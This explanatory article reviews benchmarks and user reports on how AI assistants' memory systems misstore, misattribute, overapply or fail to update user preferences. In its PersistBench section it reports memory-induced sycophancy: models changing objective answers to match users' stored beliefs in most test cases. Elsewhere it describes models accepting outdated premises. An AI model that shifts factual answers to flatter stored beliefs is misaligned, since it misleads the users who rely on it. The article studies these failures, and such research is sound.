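*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates generalization over category from other memory errors. It tests four open-source memory systems (Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem) and a baseline that stores every conversation word for word.

This test covers 100 categories, each with two to five preferences written by a language model. In the hat category, one user wears a fedora to look classic, a beanie to keep warm and a bucket hat on sunny weekends. The system receives each preference in a separate conversation. The user then asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather, and a good answer needs all three.

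GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answers the question using the entries that the system retrieves. It also acts as a judge, inspecting the full memory to find where each preference was lost. It records a storage error if the memory holds no trace of the preference, a summary error if the memory holds a distorted version, and a retrieval error if the entry is sound but the system didn't fetch it. The judge's instructions classify a preference that the system has "overgeneralized or merged with others" as a summary error, and give as examples "sushi" becoming "Asian food" and "jazz" becoming "music".

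Most of the systems failed this test because they did not retrieve all the related preferences. Generalization over category was not the main problem. StructMem, which stores memories as a graph of people, things and relations, did very badly. Mem0, which stores short separate facts, did much better, and Garg and colleagues found that it recorded one-sentence statements accurately. A-MEM writes long descriptive notes, but the extra detail did not improve retrieval.

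The result is only mildly reassuring because each preference in the test appears alone in a short, clear statement, so there is little need to merge sushi with ramen. The need to merge is much greater when a system condenses hundreds of chats into one profile, and MemFail does not test the profiles in ChatGPT or Gemini.

The judge's criterion for this test also allows an entry to omit when a preference applies. For example, one invented user likes restorative yoga when recovering from a tough run. If a system stores "User likes restorative yoga", the entry passes because the preference is still identifiable, even though it doesn't mention recovery.

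Garg and colleagues test for lost conditions separately, using invented people and pets with peculiar habits. One character, Thorne, starts building miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. In one run, the retrieved entries recorded that he built automatons and kept a chart of his motivation, but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model should have answered no, but it replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might tinker.

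In the easy version of this test, one sentence contains the whole rule. In the hard version, the habit, the condition and the link between them are spread across three sentences of a short essay, which is closer to how people reveal their habits in conversation. On the hard version, all the systems compressed too much, either changing the original or removing details needed for the answer.

Rewriting seems to cause much of this loss. The word-for-word baseline, which cannot make summary errors, did better on the tests of conditions than on MemFail's other tests, though it almost never beat all four memory systems. StructMem also did well on the tests of conditions, although it had failed on separate preferences. A-MEM's long notes reduced summary errors but used much more text. A stronger language model generally did not raise the systems' scores and sometimes lowered them.

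The judge seems reliable. When people checked 364 of its classifications, pooled across all the tasks and systems, they agreed with 50 of the 54 it had called summary errors. They counted 52 summary errors, 56 storage errors and 106 retrieval errors in the sample. Garg and colleagues designed the tests to provoke failures, so these figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter them. They also made the habits arbitrary to stop the model from guessing. In real use, it could sometimes use common sense to supply a missing condition.

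MemFail does not test for the error behind the Nirvana entry, which is storing a one-off request as a standing preference. Every preference in its test of separate preferences is meant to last, so the error can't occur there. To measure it, researchers would have to mix one-off requests with lasting preferences and count how many of the one-off requests a system stored as lasting.

### True entries used in the wrong place

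An assistant can also apply a preference too broadly when it writes an answer, even if the memory entry is accurate. In Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, describes telling a chatbot that he was trying to lose weight. The chatbot then brought this up everywhere, including when he wanted restaurant recommendations while out of town. He hadn't planned to stick to his diet on the trip.

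Mike Taylor, a technology consultant in New Jersey, once mentioned to a chatbot that he was a British expat. It later recommended a local bar for a "proper pint". Taylor told a reporter that he had moved to America for its dive bars, not for British ones. He had stated a fact about himself, not a preference, so the chatbot must have inferred the preference when it made the recommendation. Limiting memory to what users plainly state would not prevent this error.

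These two people's recollections can't show how common the problem is. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to measure it with PersistBench. Each of its 500 test cases has a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 cases, some memories come from a different part of the user's life and are irrelevant to the question. The model fails if those memories inappropriately shape its answer, which Pulipaka and colleagues call cross-domain leakage.

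Another 200 cases test memory-induced sycophancy. In these, the question calls for an objective answer, but the memories include the user's beliefs or self-image, and the model fails if it changes its answer to match them. In the remaining 100 cases, a good answer depends on the memories, so a model can't do well overall just by ignoring them.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models. Ten have publicly available weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. The other eight are proprietary, and their failure rates were:

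| Model | Leakage into unrelated subjects | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5% | 99.5% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |

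Across all 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for failing to use helpful memories. A Qwen model had the most leakage, at 91%. The worst combination of subjects was memories about education affecting answers to health questions, where the models failed 61% of the time.

These rates are much higher than users would see in ordinary use. A language model generated the cases, and Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to keep and refine those that made models fail. They then tested the cases on other models and had people check that the cases were realistic. When they paired each question with memories from a different case, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Leakage was highest when the memories had some connection to the question, such as a shared phrase or theme.

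The scoring raises the rates too. For leakage and sycophancy, each model answers every question three times and fails the case if any one answer is bad. If a single answer to a question fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in three is

1 − (1 − p)³

A model that fails 53% of cases on this measure could produce bad answers anywhere from 22% of the time, if every case were equally hard, to 53%, if it always failed some cases and never failed the rest. By the same reasoning, the median model produced sycophantic answers at least 72% of the time. So even allowing for the scoring, most models usually deferred to the stored beliefs in these cases. They did this much less often with the memories switched off.

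In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. They wrote 1,227 pairs of situations. The user has the same preference and makes the same request in both situations of a pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The assistant should recommend the hand-poured coffee if the user's wristband has plenty of credit, but the self-serve urn if the credit covers only that.

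Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations when it could pick from four ready-made replies. When it had to write its own reply, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations, including the one where it did not apply, in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs, depending on the model. They handled both situations properly in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. They did better when choosing among ready-made replies, getting both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. But even when a model chose the right reply both times, it usually still used the preference in both of its own answers.

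PairPref's scoring is strict. Another model judges the written answers, and any reliance on the preference in the wrong situation, even implicit, counts as a failure. Lu and colleagues also leave out pairs where an answer offers one option based on the preference and another without it. A real user might find such an answer helpful, so the results may make the models look worse than they are in practice.

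### Why the original conversation causes less trouble

Storing a preference in memory seems to give it more influence than the user's remark had in the original conversation. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking models open-ended questions on the same general topic as a preference but in a different scenario. Each model answered every question ten times, and another model grouped the answers that would be equally useful to the user. GPT-6 Sol averaged 3.67 different answers per question with no memory, 3.54 with the full history of the user's conversations, and 2.16 with entries written and retrieved by Mem0.

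They also measured how evenly the answers were spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the ten answers that belong to group j. H is zero when all ten are equivalent, and 1 when they split evenly between two groups. Averaged over six models and five ways of providing memory, entropy was 34.7% lower than with the full history. In about 34% of cases all ten answers were equivalent, compared with 9.5% with the full history and 6% with no memory.

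The full history contained the same remark, but it had little effect there among up to 30,000 tokens of other conversation. One of the five methods retrieves the relevant conversations without rewriting them, and it lowered entropy by about 23% compared with no memory. So some of the narrowing comes from placing the remark next to the new question. Mem0, which rewrites conversations into short facts, lowered entropy by 47%, so rewriting may add to the effect. But it doesn't always, since MemoryOS, another system that builds its own memory, lowered entropy by only 22%.

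*OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of excessive personalization, gives similar results. One of its scores measures how well an assistant avoids bringing in irrelevant memories, and more elaborate memory systems tended to do worse on it. With GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 99.9 with no memory to 77.6 with plain retrieval, 48.2 with Mem0 and 38.0 with MemU, another memory system.

Neither result means that less personalization is always better. An assistant with no memory avoids bringing up irrelevant memories only because it has none. Tan and colleagues measured how varied the answers were, not whether users preferred them, and some users would be glad to get ten versions of the same answer if it was the one they wanted.

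### The case for inferring from little evidence

People use memory partly because they don't want to repeat themselves. Del Rosario, who was annoyed by the reminders about his diet, told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Hindustan Times) that he likes the chatbot knowing his children need car seats on a road trip. Dash and colleagues found that users seldom ask an assistant to remember something, so most of these details would be lost if assistants stored only what users asked them to.

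Users never state many of their preferences. *Dynamic Long Short-Term Memory Based Memory Storage For Long Horizon LLM Interaction* (2025), which proposes a memory system, argues that an assistant can learn them from indirect cues, such as how a user reacts to its answers or small changes in the user's style. Someone who asks for a shorter version of every draft may never write "I prefer short drafts", and an assistant that waited for those words would keep producing long ones. The paper also warns that storing too much makes memories noisy and harder to retrieve, while storing too little makes the assistant less useful.

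Weak evidence is still useful. In the vegan example, one request raises the probability from 5% to 32%. That is a good reason to include a vegan dish among five dinner ideas, which does little harm if the user eats meat. But it doesn't justify no longer suggesting meat at all, which would be wrong for 95 of the 140 people who asked. The entry "User is vegan" makes the model more likely to stop suggesting meat because it presents a guess as a fact.

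Avoiding leakage does not require an assistant to ignore what it knows. In PersistBench, GPT-4o let irrelevant memories into its answers in 13% of cases, but it failed to make full use of helpful ones in 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more often, in 18% of cases, but failed to make full use of helpful memories in just 2%. Across all the models, the two kinds of failure were only weakly related.

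How much evidence is enough also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an assistant wrongly records that a user likes Nirvana, the user gets some unwanted songs. But if a user mentions a peanut allergy once, while asking about something else, an assistant that waits for a second mention might suggest a dangerous meal. Garg and colleagues also use a peanut allergy to illustrate the opposite of overgeneralization, in which a system shortens "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts" and so understates the danger.

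## How do other people's preferences get recorded as the user's?

A user who mentions a peanut allergy may be talking about someone else's. For example, a parent may ask for a nut-free birthday cake recipe because their child's friend is allergic. If the assistant then stores "User is allergic to peanuts", it attributes the friend's allergy to the parent.

Misattribution is a failure to keep track of whose preference a sentence expresses. The speaker, who wrote or said the sentence, may not be the holder, whose preference it describes. In "I'm vegetarian", the user is both. In "My father can't stand spicy food", the user is the speaker and her father is the holder. If the assistant writes "You'd probably enjoy a window seat", the assistant is the speaker, and the user may not hold the preference. A system can lose track of either the speaker or the holder. For example, an entry might correctly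 record that the user said something on 3 May but still assign her father's taste to her.

### One sentence about a father

If a user writes, "My father can't stand spicy food; what should I cook on Sunday?", the correct entry is "User's father can't stand spicy food", ideally with the date and a note that the user said so. The system should leave out the Sunday meal because it is a one-off request. The user's own taste can't be inferred from the message, since she may be asking because she normally cooks with a lot of chilli.

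One wrong entry is "User can't stand spicy food", which drops the father. Another is "User's family can't stand spicy food", which applies one man's taste to everyone related to him. These are the answers that each entry would probably lead to later:

| Stored entry | "What should I order for myself?" | "What should I order for my father?" | "What should I cook for my sister?" |
|---|---|---|---|
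| User's father can't stand spicy food | Any dish, hot or mild | A mild dish | Any dish, hot or mild |
| User can't stand spicy food | Mild dishes only | Possibly a vindaloo | A mild dish, since the user will eat it too |
| User's family can't stand spicy food | Probably mild dishes | A mild dish | A mild dish |

The entry about the family leads to the right answer whenever the father comes to dinner, so the user may not notice the mistake for months, until she cooks for a sister who loves Sichuan food.

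"User's father" is also a fairly safe label because most people have only one. Names are less reliable because a user may know two people with the same first name. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested what happens when such a user begins a message like "the standup with Alex is at". They checked the stored facts that the software added to the prompt, before any model wrote an answer. Of 1,200 test prompts, 145 (12%) contained a fact about the wrong person. All 145 came from the 223 requests with an ambiguous name, 65% of which were affected.

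In 94 of the 145 prompts, the software ranked the correct fact first but also included the other person's fact further down. The stored entries were correct in these cases, and the confusion arose at retrieval. The software could filter out facts about anyone other than the person the user is talking to, but then it might leave out facts about a user's father when she plans a family dinner with her sister.

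### Questions for a child, and accounts with several users

People often ask assistants questions for someone else. The Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished gives a hypothetical example of a parent who asks about ADHD symptoms for a child. Weeks later, the parent asks for productivity advice, and the chatbot tailors it as though the parent had attention difficulties.

The memory leaves out who the question was for. If the parent wrote "my son", the system had that information and lost it. If the parent only asked for a list of ADHD symptoms, no extraction method could recover it from the conversation. The system could still avoid the error by storing only that the user asked about ADHD, or by storing nothing. Anthropic's and Microsoft's limits on health information would probably prevent this mistake, but they would not stop the father's dislike of spicy food from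 being recorded as the user's.

Shared accounts cause a similar problem because the memory doesn't record who was typing. In another of the article's possible cases, one person uses a shared chatbot account to polish a résumé. Someone else on the account later asks an unrelated question, and the answer refers to a recent career move or suggests next steps for a job search. Each memory entry might accurately reflect the conversation it came from, but "User is looking for a new job" is true of only one of the people the software treats as "User".

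A voice assistant can compare voices to help identify who is speaking. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) argues that a shared spoken assistant must identify the speaker before it can add anything to the right person's memory. Its benchmark, LoCoMo-ID, hides the speakers' identities and tests the whole process, from recognizing each voice to answering questions that depend on who said what. The test conditions include changes in recording quality and voices that are easy to confuse. *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, counts attributing a real statement to the wrong speaker as a "binding" error. Neither approach helps when a couple types into the same account.

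### Documents, stories and simulations

Users also give assistants a lot of text they didn't write. If a user pastes in her sister's email for translation and the email says "I've gone off red meat", the "I" is her sister. If the memory leaves out who wrote the email, the preference can be mistaken for the user's. In the cover-letter example from Dash and colleagues, the user may have been helping a friend apply for a job, and the name ChatGPT stored could then be the friend's.

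*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations with 1,000 invented users. It deliberately included some messages written by a third person and others that were hypothetical examples of the kind people use to see what a chatbot can do. The researchers then asked OpenAI models questions that the models could answer well only if they had correctly identified the user's preferences.

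Overall accuracy was between 37% and 48%, and it dropped when the models had to work out who held a preference. The models had the original conversations rather than a list of short entries, so compression into memory is not the only cause of misattribution.

An assistant can record what a user said in a game or a story without recording that the user was pretending. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes a real case. Years ago he had a chatbot simulate how he would invest in the stock market, and he made it clear that this was just for fun. Almost six months later, while planning real investments, he asked a related question. The chatbot said he had invested in a fake stock from the simulation and told him how much its value had risen.

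Grush doesn't name the assistant, and he is recalling an old conversation, so we can't tell which step failed. The system might have stored "User invested in" the stock, or retrieved an accurate note about the simulation and misread it. Either way, he had said at the start that the investment was hypothetical. Users who do this can't be sure that the assistant will still treat it as hypothetical six months later.

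He also describes a more recent case in which Gemini brought a fictional country from an old alternate-history setting into an unrelated writing project. That is leakage between projects rather than misattribution, because Gemini didn't treat the country as real or as a fact about him.

### Photos, receipts and accounts in connected apps

An assistant that reads a user's email and photos draws on records that weren't made to describe the user's tastes. Woodward (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the January post announcing that Gemini could connect to other Google apps. Gemini sees hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assumes that the user loves golf, but the user doesn't love golf and goes out of love for their son.

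The photos can show where the user was, but not why they were there. Hundreds of photos add little, because they all have the same cause.

Woodward suggests that the user correct Gemini by telling it "I don't like golf". That would remove the false preference, but it wouldn't record the reason for the photos. An assistant with only that correction in memory might leave the golf course out of a weekend plan, even though the user would want to be there with their son. A more useful correction would be "User goes to the golf course because of their son".

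*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a longer Google paper on the same feature, lists mistaking another person's preferences for the user's own as a known problem. Venkatachary writes that Google saw this in testing, for instance when the model attributed a family member's interests to the user. The causes he names are shared household accounts for services such as YouTube, and research or purchases for friends and family. In his example, the model concludes from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user enjoys heavy metal, and suggests concerts nearby, but the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother.

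In the paper, Google reports that the error occurred but doesn't say how often. The golf and heavy metal stories are only illustrations.

Venkatachary also reports that the model sometimes mislabels family members, such as calling a mother a grandmother or a sibling a friend. An assistant could then avoid recording a relative's preference as the user's but still attribute it to the wrong person.

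### Suggestions the user never accepted

An assistant might suggest that a user always book aisle seats, and the user might ignore this and ask about luggage. If the system then stores "User prefers aisle seats", it has recorded the assistant's idea as the user's preference. The entry omits who made the suggestion and whether the user accepted it. In later sessions, the system can also treat the entry as evidence for further entries. The memory products tested in HaluMem often stored claims about the user that the assistant had made and the user had not confirmed.

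In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) test this error most directly. They took 50 customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and telephone service and wrote seven pairs of variants for each, 350 in all. Both variants in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it directly in one, while in the other it comes from somewhere else and the user never adopts it.

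In one variant, for example, a user asks about a cancellation policy and adds, "My home city is Asterhaven." In the other, the user asks only about the policy, and the assistant's lookup result includes a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. In other pairs, the assistant makes a suggestion, which a system might store as the user's decision, or an outside source makes one, which the system might store as the user's preference.

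Zhan and colleagues gave the conversations to seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven different sets of instructions for writing memories. They adapted five of these from existing memory software such as Mem0 and Letta. Another model judged the results. On average, when the user had not made the claim, the models

- left it out in 74.0% of cases
- stored it with its source in 8.2%
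- stored it as an unqualified fact, preference, decision or rule in 17.8%.

The models took some account of the source, since they kept 61.5% of the claims that users made themselves and only 26.0% of the claims from other sources. But when they kept a claim from another source, they left out the source about two-thirds of the time (17.8% of all such claims, out of the 26.0% kept). This happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and in the remaining one the model stored no claims from other sources.

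GPT-5.5 turned 5.2% of the claims into unqualified entries, while Gemini 3.1 Pro turned 30.4%. GPT-5.5's rate was lower partly because it stored much less.

Ordinary instructions about attribution made little difference. One set told the model to present the assistant's contributions as recommendations, and its error rate was 17.1%. Another set told the model not to add any details of provenance, and its rate was 16.4%. More specific instructions worked much better. Zhan and colleagues started from a minimal set of instructions, then marked the claim as something the model had to store, and finally also told the model to preserve the source and whether the user had endorsed it:

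| Instructions | Left out | Stored with its source | Stored without its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 74.7% | 3.7% | 21.6% |
| Must store the marked claim | 16.5% | 27.7% | 55.8% |
| Must store the claim and preserve its source | 17.5% | 72.6% | 9.9% |

With the last set of instructions, the models lost the source of about one stored claim in eight. In real use, nobody marks the sentence whose source needs to be kept, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

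Zhan and colleagues planted a claim in every conversation and tested adapted instructions rather than finished products, so their 17.8% doesn't estimate how often users encounter the problem. That average also combines preferences with addresses, rules and other facts. Because they varied who made the claim, their results don't show how often a system would confuse a user with her father when she is the one speaking.

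It is not known how often ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot records other people's preferences as the user's. Garimella found that 5.8% of ChatGPT memory entries identify other people, but that figure doesn't measure misattribution, because an entry that names the user's father may be correct.

### Entries that keep the source

Models can give the wrong answer even when an entry identifies whose preference it records. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving models a ready-made entry and a later task that depended on it, such as filling in a detail on a form. When the entry included no source, the models acted on it about half the time, whether or not the user had made the original claim. When the entry attributed the claim to someone else, they still acted on it in 40.5% of cases, compared with 53.6% when it attributed the claim to the user.

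*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that records the evidence and scope of each entry, and tests it with ten stories about gifts. In one, a user says she has got into jasmine tea lately, later buys some as a birthday present for her sister, and then asks what she could buy for herself. All ten stored memories noted that the item was a gift for the sister. Even so, one answering model recommended the same item to the user all ten times, and another did so nine times.

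These answers count as errors in the test, but many people would have given the same ones. The user had already said she liked jasmine tea, and buying some for her sister doesn't change that. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore doesn't measure misattribution on its own.

Their test of preferences that hold only in a partner's company is more informative. For example, a user might eat vegetarian food with her partner but not alone. The system recorded this condition in all ten memories. When the user asked about something to do or eat by herself, a Qwen model correctly set the preference aside all ten times, while a DeepSeek model did so only twice. Ten questions are too few for a precise rate, but the two models handled the same kind of entries very differently.

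### Moving a profile to another assistant

When a user moves a profile from one assistant to another, most of the evidence that could reveal a misattribution stays behind. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, describes the mock-up that Google published with Gemini's import tool in March 2026. In it, the user pastes in a "User Onboarding Memory Log", whose text describes it as "a durable synthesis" of the person's stored memories. Gaertner points out that this synthesis was assembled from asides across months of chats and that nobody wrote it.

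Suppose the log contains the line "User can't stand spicy food" because the user once asked what to cook for her father, who dislikes it. In the old assistant, she might still find that chat, but in the new one she has only the line in the log.

The import can also make the old assistant's words look like the user's, because the user pastes them into the new assistant. If the new assistant treats pasted text as the user's own statement, a guess by the old assistant will appear to be something the user said about herself. The same would happen to an ignored suggestion about aisle seats or to a stock from a game.

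The user can read the text before she imports it and delete what is wrong. If she eats spicy food every week, she is likely to catch a claim that she hates it. "User's family can't stand spicy food" is easier to miss, because it is true of her father.

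## Why do outdated preferences stay in use?

A memory entry can be correct when the system writes it and wrong months later. Suppose the vegetarian user who asked for packed lunches in May starts eating fish in August. The sentence "User is vegetarian" stays in memory, and the assistant keeps leaving fish out of her lunches until something prompts the system to revise the entry.

How easily the system finds an outdated preference depends on how the change shows up in the user's conversations. If an entry concerns a trip in July, software can tell from the date when it is outdated. If the user writes "I eat fish now", she directly contradicts an entry that says she doesn't, but the system still has to connect the two. If she only asks how long cooked salmon keeps in the fridge, this could be an implicit conflict, in which a later remark implies that an earlier memory is no longer true, or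 the salmon could be her husband's.

### Entries that expire by date

OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT they are in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight. After returning home to California, the user asks one evening for take-out that is still open. If the memory still places them in Singapore, ChatGPT calculates that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning there and suggests 24-hour places in the city, starting with McDonald's. With an updated memory, ChatGPT suggests restaurants near the user's home and gives their Saturday closing times.

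The rebuilt system's background process is meant to prevent this by rewriting the trip's entry in the past tense once July is over. The entry still records the trip, which may help when the user asks where to travel next, but no longer implies that the user is there.

To make this change, the process needs the date of the user's remark. Another of OpenAI's examples is a memory that the user is planning a birthday party for "next Saturday", and without a date nobody could tell which Saturday that was. Some remarks give no end date. A user who asks for dinner in Singapore tonight doesn't say when the trip ends, so the system has to infer that from later chats or from how long such trips usually last.

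The end of July also doesn't prove that the user travelled. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the rewritten memory would be false, and it would sound more certain than the plan it replaced.

Most preferences have no end date. OpenAI's score of 75.1% for staying current comes from questions about the passage of time, so it is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT would detect a change in a user's diet.

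### Changes the user states outright

Even when a user states a change clearly, as in "I eat fish now," the system still has to store the new fact, retire the old one, and use the new one in its answers. In HaluMem's tests, only one memory product made more than half of the updates correctly.

If the system stores the new fact but keeps the old one, retrieval determines which of them goes into the model's prompt. Deng and Sinchaisri found that keyword search, which ranks entries by the words they share with a request, put an outdated fact into the prompt for 80% of 480 requests. An old entry and its replacement often share the same words with the request, so this ranking doesn't favor the newer one.

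When a small language model reordered the results by time, the stale share fell to 38.1%, but only 30.2% of requests got a clean result. Deng and Sinchaisri's own system uses fixed rules for this step. It served no stale facts, although 10.6% of its results were wrong in other ways.

Even dates may not help if the system handles them badly. *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark of stale retrieval, includes a system that returns only an entry's creation and update times, not the date from which the memory holds. An updated entry also keeps the metadata of its original writer.

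A model can also use an old preference even when the memory records the change. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested this with 120 questions about changed preferences, using a memory that listed the old and new version of each preference. Only 30.8% of the answers reflected the current preference, and 29% reverted to the old one.

In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as such changes accumulate. They simulated the conversations of ten professionals over a week, a month and a quarter. In the quarterly version, each user has nearly 2,000 sessions on average and adds, changes or withdraws about 1,170 pieces of information. Changes and withdrawals make up 37% of these operations.

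Most memory tests give credit for mentioning the right facts and take nothing off for using outdated ones as well. Uddin and colleagues score each answer with a formula that does both:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA))

λ = N_forget ÷ (N_presence + N_forget)

MPA is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. N_presence and N_forget count the current and outdated facts that the judges check for, so λ makes the penalty larger when a larger share of these facts is outdated. Suppose a recommendation should reflect three current preferences and ignore one outdated one. An answer that uses all four gets MPA = 1, FAA = 0 and λ = ¼, so it scores 0.75 instead of the 1 it would get without the penalty.

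The six memory systems tested relied more on information they should have dropped as the history grew longer. Their average penalty for this rose from 18.2 points with a week of history to 29.5 with three months, out of a total score of 300. For language models that read the conversations directly, the penalty fell from 32.6 points to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues explain that it fell because the longer histories did not fit into the models' input, so the models lost relevant facts altogether.

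Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations from the memory system that had performed best at recommending. They attributed 16 to outdated memory and 7 to incomplete retrieval of the user's preferences. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system recommended a historical biography.

The sample is small, with only 25 errors from one system. If these errors are a random draw, the true share due to outdated memory could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Incomplete retrieval was the main problem in the benchmark's other two tasks, accounting for 18 of 25 errors in recalling facts and all 25 in reasoning about them. Outdated memory seems to cause errors mainly in recommendations, which depend most on the user's tastes.

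These tests used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *When Memory Spans Months*, a post by Genies, where some of the researchers work, mentions spot checks on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and calls the overall results humbling.

### Implicit conflicts

People often reveal a change without announcing it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a benchmark from such cases, which they released in May 2026. They treat the user as a changing hidden state, which the assistant can infer from conversations but never observe directly:

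S_t = {v_t(a) | a ∈ A}

Here A is a set of attributes, such as where the user lives, their health and how they get to work, and v_t(a) is the value of attribute a at time t. Each message is partial evidence about a few of these values. A user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day gives evidence about their commute. If they write months later that they broke a leg, they give evidence about their health. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute needs to take it into account.

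Chao and colleagues define an implicit conflict by two conditions. The new message must make the old belief untenable, given ordinary knowledge of the world. They write this as

m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a)

where m_n is the new message, K is world knowledge and v_o(a) is the value that an earlier message supported. In addition, neither the new message nor any message since the old one may explicitly deny or correct that value. "I no longer cycle to work" would fail this condition, and so would "Actually, I take the bus now".

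In a Type I conflict, the earlier and later messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute makes another outdated, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Type II conflicts are harder because the system has to work out how the two attributes are connected as well as notice the change.

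The benchmark has 200 scenarios of each type, covering more than 100 everyday topics. Language models wrote the old and new remarks, and people reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues then expanded each remark into a short conversation and placed the pair among 48 filler conversations, creating a history of about 150,000 tokens. They removed any filler that might relate to the changed attribute, so the new remark is the only clue to the change.

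Each scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in all. For a user who used to cycle, they might be:

- Does the user still commute by bike? (Asked directly)
- Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan? (Old state assumed)
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? (Unprompted)

To pass the last of these, the model has to think of the broken leg by itself and suggest something suitable, such as a taxi. These are some of the results:

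| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I: asked directly | 92.0% | 76.0% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 17.0% |
| Type I: old state assumed | 30.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Type I: unprompted | 71.0% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| Type II: asked directly | 69.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 21.5% | 3.5% |
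| Type II: old state assumed | 14.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Type II: unprompted | 55.0% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 31.3% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 17.8% | 8.3% |

The language models read the conversation history directly, while the memory systems LightMem and Mem0 used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. Of the five existing memory systems in the study, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini alone. The other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%.

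Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always recognized a Type I change when asked about it, but when a question assumed the old state, the model corrected that assumption only 30% of the time. It had the evidence in both cases, but in the second it usually accepted the question's wording, which supported the older remark.

This is the least realistic of the three tests. Its questions refer to "the user" in the third person, as if someone who had missed the news were asking. In practice, the user usually asks the questions herself, and she knows whether her leg is broken. If she requests a bike maintenance plan, she may be planning for when the cast comes off, or the leg may already have healed. A score of 30% shows how easily the model accepts a false premise, but failures on the unprompted questions probably harm users more, because those questions resemble ordinary requests.

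Some Type II scenarios are also deliberately obscure. Chao and colleagues generated them by instructing a model to act as a mystery novelist who plants innocuous clues in casual dialogue. In one example, a user accustomed to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The model being tested should conclude that the user has moved, though the user might be on holiday. Human reviewers rejected cases that relied on loose associations, but Type II changes in real conversations may often be easier to spot.

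Another Gemini model graded the answers, and its grades matched human ones for 95.8% of 240 answers. On the unprompted questions, it rejected 7 of the 42 answers that people accepted. The unprompted scores are therefore a little too low, but not nearly enough to explain most systems' results.

Chao and colleagues also examined attention in two Qwen models. Attention is how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it processes a new part. When processing the question, the models drew on both the old and the new conversation. But when processing the new conversation, they drew on the old one only weakly, hardly more than on an unrelated conversation next to it. This suggests that the models did little to reconcile the two before they reached the question. The analysis covered at most 20 cases in each group and can't establish what caused the errors.

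### Why LightMem kept the old entries

A memory system could avoid this problem by retiring the old entry when the new remark arrives. Chao and colleagues traced how LightMem handles such updates. When it stores new evidence, LightMem retrieves existing entries that may need an update. The top three included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. That works out to about 2% of all cases, or 8 of the 400 scenarios.

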